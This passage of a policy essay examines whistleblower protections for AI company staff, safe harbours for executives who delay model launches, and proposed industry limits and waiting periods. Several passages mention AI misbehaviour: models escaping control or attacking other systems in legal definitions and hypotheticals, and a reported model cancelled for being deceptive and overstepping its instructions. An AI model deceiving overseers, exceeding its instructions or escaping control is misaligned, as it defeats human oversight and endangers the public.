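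The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the state's AI transparency law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their boss, or a colleague in a similar safety role with authority to investigate.

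A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, nor would a cyberattack directed by a human, however large. Ryan Beiermeister's objection to sexual content in ChatGPT would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

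Employees without safety duties have a narrower protection. An older California law covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and SB 53 made that law more useful by placing new legal requirements on AI companies. An engineer, for example, can now report that a company isn't following its own published framework or has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, can't count on either protection. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to SB 53.

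Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports with directors every quarter. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to claim protection from retaliation. Someone whose belief is sincere but lacks reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if a manager identified and fired them.

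Lawyers disagree about what retaliation would cost a company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the Institute for Law & AI puts the limit at $10,000. The lower figure looks better supported, because the whistleblower section contains no million-dollar penalty. Either sum is trivial for OpenAI. A lawsuit by a fired researcher is a more serious threat, since the researcher's lost unvested shares could be worth millions, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that employees may have to litigate over which remedies they can get.

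### Europe and Congress

The European Union protects more kinds of people. Its Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. Since 2 August 2026, it has explicitly covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Before then, people who reported such violations had to rely mostly on confidentiality, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explained, although some could use existing rules on product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

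To qualify for protection under the EU's whistleblower directive, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and may have revealed a violation. There is no threshold of 50 casualties. The European Commission also runs an online inbox where people who work with AI providers can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. But the directive works through each member country's laws, so it may be of little use to a researcher in San Francisco with a California contract.

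The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill stalled in July when a vote to begin debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The Act was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

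The Act, if passed, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this standard is much easier to meet than California's, because courts have never taken the phrase to require a catastrophe. The Act would cover reports inside the company as well as to the government, and it would stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. An employee who won could receive double back pay, but the Act offers no reward like those under the False Claims Act.

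The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. Since Anthropic's listing, that has included Anthropic researchers who reasonably believe and report that the company is lying to its investors about safety.

### What companies promise

Company policies can cover concerns that the law leaves out, but some companies promise much more than others. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the position in January 2026, including scores from the Future of Life Institute for how clearly each company exempts safety whistleblowing from its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements:

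| Company | Had it published its full whistleblowing policy? | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but it had promised to | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Google | No | 7 |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |

A score of zero means that the company had disclosed no such exemption. It might have one that only its staff can read.

OpenAI lets employees raise concerns anonymously through a hotline, and may pass some of these concerns to the board's audit committee. It bans retaliation but still forbids revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects (OpenAI (2026)). AIWI worries that the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that staff can't enforce, that the company could use lawyer-client confidentiality to keep its investigations secret, and that investigators may not be independent of executives. Courts sometimes treat a company policy as part of the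 employment contract, but employers often add a sentence to the policy to prevent that.

### What the rules miss

These laws mostly protect people who disclose information. They are a poor fit for someone who argues that the company should wait, and a worse one for someone who orders it to:

| What the person does | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a regulator about a catastrophic danger | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, if it may involve a violation of EU law | Yes |
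| Tells a manager about the same danger | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Argues for more testing without evidence of serious danger | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Orders a delay | Not for the order itself | Not for the order itself | Not for the order itself |
| Shares concerns with a non-profit evaluator | No | Only in limited circumstances | Probably not |

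A researcher who tells a manager, "This model gave testers a workable recipe for a nerve agent", is disclosing a danger. But if the researcher says, "We don't understand this model well enough, and six more weeks would help", that is an opinion about how to run the company. The researcher may well be right, and the lack of evidence may be the very reason to wait, but a court could find that there was no disclosure to protect. Researchers who want protection should therefore put the specific danger and the evidence for it in writing.

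It shouldn't matter that the manager has already seen the test results. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a nightclub employee complained to the owner about unpaid wages, which the owner presumably knew about. The California Supreme Court held that telling an employer something it already knows can be a disclosure under the state's general whistleblower law. A court would probably read the same word in SB 53 the same way.

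The protection is less clear when reporting danger is part of the employee's job. The general law explicitly protects such reports, but SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't mention them. An employer could argue that a safety researcher who hands in a worrying evaluation is only doing routine work and so isn't protected. A court might reject that argument because it would be strange to exclude these reports when SB 53 gives its special protection only to people with safety duties.

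If a board dismisses an executive for ordering a delay to a launch, the executive can't sue under SB 53 over that decision alone. They might have a claim if they had also warned the board of a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The board could reply that it had accepted the warning and disagreed only about the schedule.

### Proving that a warning led to a dismissal

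Under SB 53, the employee first has to show that a protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The law helps employees most at the second step. If a jury thought there was a 70% chance that the company would have fired the researcher even without the warning, that would be enough for the company to win an ordinary civil case. Here the company needs clear and convincing evidence, which requires a high probability, so it would probably lose.

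Sarbanes-Oxley also uses the contributing-factor test, and in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) the US Supreme Court ruled that employees suing under that law needn't prove that the employer meant to retaliate. This helps employees because managers seldom record an intention to punish someone. An employee can also ask a California court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up. Such an order can't stop the company from disciplining the person for unrelated conduct.

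### If the company cites a confidentiality breach

Imagine a safety researcher who warns a manager in writing that a model could escape its test environment and attack other companies, causing billions of dollars in damage. A month later, the company finds that the researcher has sent internal files to an outside evaluator, and it fires the researcher for that.

The warning is probably protected, but sending the files isn't, because a non-profit evaluator is not on SB 53's list of recipients. The researcher would need evidence that the warning also contributed to the firing, such as an email in which the manager complained about it, or signs that it led the company to search the researcher's account. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired someone who sent the same files without giving any warning. It should win if it has caught ten such people and dismissed nine, but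 it will struggle if it only reprimanded most of them.

The result could have been quite different if the researcher had sent the files to the state's attorney general. SB 53 bars companies from using a contract or policy to prevent a protected disclosure to that office. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity might not help someone reporting a danger that is still legal, and it doesn't cover disclosures to evaluators or reporters. The EU's directive offers more protection. People aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation, and the employer must prove that a later dismissal had another cause.

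SB 53 might give little help to the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. Even if OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni purely for talking to outside safety organisations, the law might not protect those conversations, because such organisations aren't on its list either. The researchers wrote their joint letter to the board after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them. They would have a better claim if they could point to earlier warnings inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the transparency law, and link those warnings to the dismissals.

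If they managed that, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. A court would want to know whether OpenAI had banned that setting, how many other employees used it, and why the company had checked these three phones. The missing messages would make it harder for OpenAI to prove what the researchers had shared, though a jury might also wonder why the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

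## Would a safe harbour for good-faith safety decisions offset the penalties?

Whistleblower law does little to protect a chief executive whose board dismisses them for ordering a delay, because an order isn't a disclosure. A safe harbour for good-faith safety decisions could provide some of that protection. Several other AI proposals are also called "safe harbours", but none of them would protect this chief executive.

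### Four protections that share a name

| Who gets protection | From what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers who test AI models | Account bans and lawsuits from the company | Depends mostly on companies' own promises |
| Companies that meet a safety standard | Lawsuits over harm their models do | California, Illinois and Congress have considered it but not enacted it |
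| Companies that disclose what an audit found | Fines or lawsuits that rely on the audit | No AI version appears to be in force |
| People who order, approve or recommend a precaution | Lawsuits over what it cost the company | No AI version appears to be in force |

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed protections for outsiders who test released models for flaws. The leading companies' terms of service banned much of this testing, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. These promises wouldn't cover the damage to career and reputation that an employee risks, which is far worse than losing an account.

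The most contested proposals would protect companies. The first version of California's SB 813 would have granted civil immunity for harm caused by AI models if private bodies approved by the attorney general had certified them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described the protection more narrowly, as a defence that developers could raise against certain claims. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the non-profit behind the idea, planned to revise the legal protection and take the proposal to other states.

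California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but by then it had changed into a bill that creates a commission to write standards for AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, lists no immunity for developers. It mentions only that failing to meet one of the new standards wouldn't by itself make a company liable.

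In Illinois, OpenAI backed a much broader shield, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill, SB 3444, covers disasters in which a frontier model helps to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or to cause $1 billion of property damage. Formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, it would protect a developer from liability if the developer had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model, unless it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely negligent would still be protected. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* lists no action since.

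The federal RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when an AI product makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish documents on how the product works and where it fails, and update them within 30 days of finding a serious new flaw. Recklessness would again remove the protection. Congress has not passed the bill.

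A liability shield for companies could make precautions less attractive to them. In the earlier example, a delay costs $100 million and removes a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss. If $6 billion of that loss were compensation to victims and a new law cancelled it, the company's expected loss from going ahead would fall from $200 million to $80 million. The delay would then cost the company more than it saved, although the danger to the public would be the same. SB 3444 would counteract this only where the developer's own protocol called for the delay, because a developer that ignored its protocol would lose the shield.

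Companies may also want protection for what they reveal about themselves. A candid audit that criticises a company's monitoring is useful to the public, but victims' lawyers could also use it against the company after an accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency handles a similar problem by cutting fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow best practice and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability.

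Illinois has instead chosen to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will make it the first state to do so when it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers will have to publish summaries of the audit findings, even if the findings are unfavourable. The Act also protects employees who raise safety concerns, but this is another form of whistleblower protection.

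None of these measures would protect someone who orders a delay. SB 3444 defines a developer as a person or organisation that has trained a frontier model, but it concerns harm that a model causes, not sales that a company loses by delaying a release. The closest existing protections are still the business judgment rule and the extra freedom that directors of public benefit corporations have.

### Draft terms for a decision-maker's safe harbour

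A rule for individuals might look like this:

| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Directors, officers, employees and contractors of a frontier AI developer who order, approve or formally recommend a covered decision |
| Which decisions count? | Delaying, limiting, cancelling or withdrawing the training, internal use or release of a model, or moving staff and computing power to safeguards, mainly to reduce a risk of serious harm |
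| What record shows good faith? | A dated note, written before the decision or within seven days in an emergency, that gives the danger, the evidence for and against it, the alternatives, the likely cost, and a date for review |
| What does the person get? | Freedom from damages to the company or its shareholders for the cost of the decision, with the company paying legal fees as they arise |
| What falls outside? | Decisions by people who profit from the delay at the company's expense, false records, misleading investors, insider trading, secret deals with rivals, harm to outsiders, and any decision to go ahead |

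The word "mainly" is there because motives are often mixed. A model may be dangerous and also behind schedule, and an executive may welcome a safety reason to delay it. The US Justice Department faced the same difficulty with security researchers who break into computers. Its definition of good faith, which Longpre and colleagues quote, requires them to use what they learn "primarily to promote security or safety". A court could apply a similar test to a delay.

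The emergency exception matters because someone who finds an AI agent breaking into another company's systems should stop it first and write the note later. The protection would lapse at the review date unless someone looked at the evidence again, so a six-week delay couldn't turn into a year unnoticed. The note must include evidence against the danger, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to present a commercial decision as a safety one.

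Critics could fairly call the safe harbour lopsided, because it protects someone who stops a launch in good faith but not someone who approves one in good faith. Those who approve launches would still be protected by the business judgment rule, as everyone is now. Extending the safe harbour to them would also reduce the personal risk of going ahead with a launch, which would work against its purpose.

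A safe harbour would help directors little, because exculpation and the business judgment rule already protect them well. It would help chief executives and other officers more, since Delaware doesn't let a company's charter free them from damages in suits brought on the company's behalf. It would do almost nothing for ordinary researchers, because shareholders rarely have a reason to sue them.

### The argument that it would work

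Supporters of a safe harbour for decision-makers have to believe that people who could order a worthwhile precaution hold back because of the personal penalties they might face, and that lawsuits account for a large part of those penalties. They also have to believe that the rule would remove most of the legal risk, and that the remaining penalties for ordering the precaution would be smaller than the penalties for going ahead without it.

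AI executives plausibly hold back on safety precautions for fear of losing their jobs. American workers filed more safety complaints when higher unemployment benefits made job loss less costly, and AI executives probably feel the same pressure, though nobody has measured it among them.

The claim about lawsuits is much weaker. No shareholder appears to have sued an AI company's leaders for delaying a model, and such a suit would have little chance of succeeding. The penalties in the disputed cases at Google, OpenAI and xAI were dismissals and lost influence.

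The rule would also remove less of the legal burden than it seems to. Immunity prevents a judgment, but a shareholder can still file a suit claiming that the note was false or that the executive secretly wanted to help a rival. The executive then has to spend a year arguing about good faith instead of the delay. Making the company pay the lawyers would relieve the executive of the expense, but it wouldn't shorten the case.

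### The $40,000 test

The manager in the earlier example faces an expected personal cost of $100,000 for delaying and $60,000 for not delaying. The first figure can be split into a legal part and a career part, and immunity removes only the legal part. The manager therefore switches to delaying only if

$100,000 − legal part < $60,000

which means that the legal part must exceed $40,000.

| Legal part of the $100,000 | Cost of delaying after immunity | Manager prefers |
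|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | Not to delay |
| $5,000 | $95,000 | Not to delay |
| $30,000 | $70,000 | Not to delay |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | Neither |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | To delay |

The manager's expected legal cost is unlikely to reach $40,000. That would take, for example, an 8% chance of a lawsuit that cost the manager $500,000 after insurance and any help from the company. A 1% chance of the same lawsuit gives an expected cost of $5,000. In the original example, the whole penalty was damage to the manager's career, so legal immunity would not reduce it.

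The threshold would be higher if the safe harbour worked imperfectly. If it removed only 80% of the legal cost of delaying, it would change the manager's mind only if that cost exceeded $50,000. Protecting decisions to launch as well would also raise the threshold. If that protection cut the cost of going ahead from $60,000 to $40,000, even a safe harbour that removed the whole legal cost of delaying would change the manager's mind only if that cost exceeded $60,000.

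Immunity could still change a close decision. Suppose the company has become more tolerant of caution, so that delaying costs the manager $63,000, including $5,000 in legal costs. Immunity would reduce the total to $58,000, just below the cost of going ahead.

The manager's decision also depends more on the legal risk they perceive than on the actual risk. Someone who has heard that directors "must" maximise profits may think that a delay carries an 8% risk of a ruinous lawsuit when the real figure is a small fraction of that. A clear statute would correct this mistake, but so would an hour with a competent company lawyer, which is much easier to arrange.

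### Directors who were legally safe and still paid

Directors who adopted poison pills already had most of the protection a safe harbour could offer. Adopting a pill was legal, their companies could insure them, and most large companies' charters exempted them from damages for carelessness. The poison pill research found that they still became 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to leave a board each year and received fewer invitations to join new ones.

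These directors faced little legal danger to begin with. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched 25 years of American cases and found only 13 in which non-executive directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Losing a board seat after a poison pill was far more common.

The comparison shows that people can face career penalties even when they have strong legal protection. It can't show that legal protection is useless, because all the directors had it. Nobody knows how many would have refused to adopt a poison pill if they could have lost their homes in a lawsuit.

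### Excuses, insurers and approval

The arithmetic leaves out some indirect effects, which supporters of a safe harbour might reasonably weigh more heavily. An executive who doesn't want to delay can tell the safety team that the company's duty to shareholders forbids it. That is usually wrong, but a researcher may not know it. If a statute plainly protected a decision to delay, the executive would have to admit to choosing speed, and the researcher could take the argument to the board. This benefit doesn't depend on how likely a lawsuit is.

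A safe harbour might also make insurers and company lawyers less of an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurers of directors and officers were allowed to exclude all AI-related claims, their policies might not cover a shareholder's suit over a delay, and immunity would be much more valuable to executives. But insurers probably worry more about accidents than about lost sales, so most of them should already like a cautious executive.

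A safe harbour may be most valuable for the official approval it gives, which could help observers tell a prudent manager from a timid one. In the earlier invented example, prudent managers delay only the one launch in ten that is dangerous and timid ones delay half of all launches, so a delay alone raises the chance that the manager is timid from 50% to 83%.

The written record could change that. Suppose timid managers delay all the dangerous launches and many harmless ones, and managers can write a convincing note only when a launch is dangerous. Timid managers would then have convincing notes for one in five of their delays, and prudent managers for all of theirs. Since timid managers order five times as many delays, the two groups produce equal numbers of convincing notes. An observer who reads one should return the chance that the manager is timid to 50%, where it was before the delay.

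So the paperwork might help the manager more than the immunity does. But it helps only if a future employer, or someone that employer trusts, can read and judge it, and most companies would never share a confidential risk assessment with outsiders. An independent auditor's certificate that good evidence supported the delay could be easier to share.

### What immunity has done elsewhere

Research on company directors suggests that fewer lawsuits can encourage long-term decisions. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso, 2021) studied 23 American states that made it harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf. Companies there then spent more on research and development and produced more highly cited patents. This is the best evidence for a safe harbour, because research, like a precaution, costs money now for an uncertain benefit later.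 But an AI company that felt freer to invest might just as easily spend the money on a faster launch.

In 2001, Nevada freed directors and officers from damages for most careless decisions, going further than Delaware. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, found that Nevada companies lost value afterwards, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had made some managers behave better. Ofer Eldar (2018), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, found no such harm and possible benefits for small companies. Companies choose where to incorporate, so it is difficult to compare Nevada companies with others. Neither study measured whether immunity protected directors' careers.

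In medicine, safe harbours have mostly had small effects. *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety* (Allen Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that protecting doctors who followed clinical guidelines would have changed the result in about 1% of them. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina went further and required patients to prove gross negligence in emergency care. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Daniel Waxman and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors there ordered about as many scans and admitted about as many patients as before. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%.

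Complete immunity seems to matter more. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared American military patients who could sue with those who couldn't. Hospital spending on patients who couldn't sue was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors order extra tests partly because patients can sue them. If AI companies are also cautious partly because accident victims can sue, a bill that shielded them from those suits would probably make them less cautious. The lack of measurable harm to patients doesn't mean that testing a frontier model less would be harmless too.

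Aviation has the most encouraging record. An American pilot who makes an inadvertent mistake can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration then normally waives any fine or licence suspension, unless the pilot has a recent violation or the case involves a crime or an accident. In Denmark, a 2001 law let aviation staff report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Peter Nørbjerg wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that the country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the next year, up from 15. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50, presumably because controllers had stopped hiding these incidents.

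The increase in reports shows that the protection made people willing to say more, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer. The protection worked because pilots fear losing their licences, and the agency that can take them away promises not to. At an AI company the employer imposes most of the penalties, so a promise from a court or regulator wouldn't cover them. Many American airlines have signed agreements with the regulator and the pilots' union that do cover penalties from the employer. The airline promises not to discipline pilots for mistakes they report, and a committee with a member from each of the three parties decides which reports qualify.

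### Abuse and negligence

An executive could misuse a safe harbour for decision-makers to help another company they own, or to pass off a model's poor performance as a safety problem. The draft excludes both, but somebody would have to prove the real motive, which would be hard if the executive had planned the pretext and written a convincing note to support it.

A more likely problem is that the notes become routine paperwork. Once a note brings immunity, lawyers will write a template, and every delay will come with the same text. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a similar worry about laws that require risk reports, which companies such as xAI or Meta could game if they wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. An auditor could check a sample of the notes against the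 test results, which would at least make it risky to write a false one.

There is less reason to fear that a safe harbour would cause many unnecessary delays, because it would barely reduce the career penalty for stopping a launch. That penalty would still deter people from stopping launches without good reason, but it would also continue to deter many justified delays.

The draft rule shouldn't shield negligence towards the public either, because it covers only claims by the company and its shareholders. If a company withdrew a model that hospitals relied on, and a patient died because nobody had warned the hospitals, the family could still sue. Bills that shield companies, like SB 3444, are much more dangerous in this respect. A developer could publish a vague protocol, follow it exactly, and escape liability for a disaster that a careful competitor would have prevented. The bill calls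 for a high-level summary of the developer's tests, but it lets the developer redact the summary and doesn't require an independent reviewer to assess whether the tests were any good.

Amodei opposes that trade. In a passage that thezvi quotes and strongly agrees with, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that they should answer for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. OpenAI took the opposite position, at least in Illinois, by supporting SB 3444. A narrow rule protecting individuals is compatible with either position. The political risk is that a legislature would start with that rule and add the company shield during negotiations, because companies have more lobbyists than safety managers do.

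### Protecting jobs and shares

If most of the penalty comes through a person's career, a remedy has to change what the employer can do. Delaying gives the manager a 10% chance of losing $1 million, an average loss of $100,000, while going ahead costs $60,000 on average. The manager would therefore delay if the possible loss fell below $600,000, or if its likelihood fell below 6%.

Protecting shares reduces the size of the loss. A company could promise that anyone it dismisses within a year of a covered decision keeps the shares they were due to receive in that year, unless an outside reviewer finds serious misconduct. If this preserved $500,000 of the manager's $1 million, delaying would cost the manager $50,000 on average, and the manager would delay. Immunity would achieve as much only if the legal risk were implausibly large.

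An employee who expects to lose their job could exploit a safe harbour by falsely claiming to have found a grave danger and recommending a delay. Requiring written evidence would screen out the crudest attempts, and the company could exclude anyone who had already received notice of poor performance. The safe harbour would also have to be written into a contract, since staff may not be able to enforce a policy.

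Money can't restore influence. A safety researcher who keeps all their shares but loses access to the next model may have lost what they cared about most. A right to return to the job could help, but it is awkward for senior people because a chief executive can't work with a head of safety they no longer trust. For directors, a fixed term that shareholders can't cut short without good cause would protect their influence better than a payment.

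### Letting outsiders see the reasons

An independent reviewer could make penalties less likely by making it harder for a company to use a pretext. Before dismissing someone who had recently urged or ordered a precaution, the company would give the reviewer its reasons, its evidence, and a record of how it had treated others who did the same thing. The reviewer would publish only a short finding. For example, a reviewer could have examined the evidence behind OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang without publishing it.

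Some of the necessary oversight already exists. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Illinois's SB 315 will require auditors to assess a large developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry them out. An auditor could reasonably ask why the last such person left, but the law doesn't appear to require this, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may prefer not to ask.

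Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would be better placed to notice that a safety team had lost its meetings or computing power. Anthropic has begun working with some. thezvi writes that the companies haven't given evaluators quite that much access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators would also need their own guarantee, or a company could quietly end their access after an unwelcome report.

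### Deciding before anyone has to

A manager takes less blame for a delay that the company agreed to in advance. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. If every leading company stopped at the same point, no manager would look unusually timid, and customers would have no faster competitor to switch to.

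Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

so a lower number means better predictions. He expects new and transformative abilities to appear as models reach roughly 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes.

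Davidmanheim objects that companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, with a total score of 900. A model that splits the text into 1,300 tokens averages 0.69 per token, which is inside Pachocki's window, while one that splits it into 1,800 averages 0.5 and seems to have crossed a limit that the first has only just reached. Companies could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, and Pachocki said that the limits should use other measurements too.

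The lack of detail is a bigger obstacle. Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it might apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Rivals that agree to slow down may also face problems under competition law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A safe harbour that protects safety agreements from competition law might therefore help more than one that protects against shareholder suits.

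An agreed limit moves the pressure to whoever has to certify that monitoring has improved enough for the company to go on. A researcher who refuses to sign would be as unpopular as one who asked for a delay. Limits also don't cover dangers that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and overstepped its instructions, problems that a good score for predicting text wouldn't have revealed.

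### Waiting periods that the law requires

Amodei proposes putting part of the delay into law. A company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next frontier model, but it could use the new model for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Lotz reported that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

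Such a law would require the manager to wait 60 days, so there would be no decision for a colleague to resent or a shareholder to challenge. Domestic rivals would have to wait too. In the example, this could cut the chance of a penalty from 10% to almost nothing, which immunity or an independent reviewer is unlikely to do.

The rule covers only one use of a model, though. A company could still release the model to the public on the first day, so the rule wouldn't help a manager who wanted to postpone the launch. Amodei's other proposals go further and would let regulators block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators would then make the hardest decisions instead of the manager, but they would still depend on what the company's researchers were willing to tell them, and those researchers would need protection from retaliation.

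A legal minimum wait can also become the longest that anyone dares to ask for. If the law requires 60 days and a researcher finds a serious problem on the 59th, colleagues will say that the company has already waited as long as it must. Asking for more time is then as risky for the researcher as it was before the law, and the argument for it is weaker. An agency with the power to extend the wait could handle the request instead, provided it acts within days and doesn't tell the company who reported the problem.

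Congress may not pass any of this soon. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, although Democrats gained seats in both houses in the November midterm elections, as The Straits Times noted. Some Democrats want much more than a waiting period. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). AI companies can add share protection and outside review to their employment contracts without waiting for Congress.
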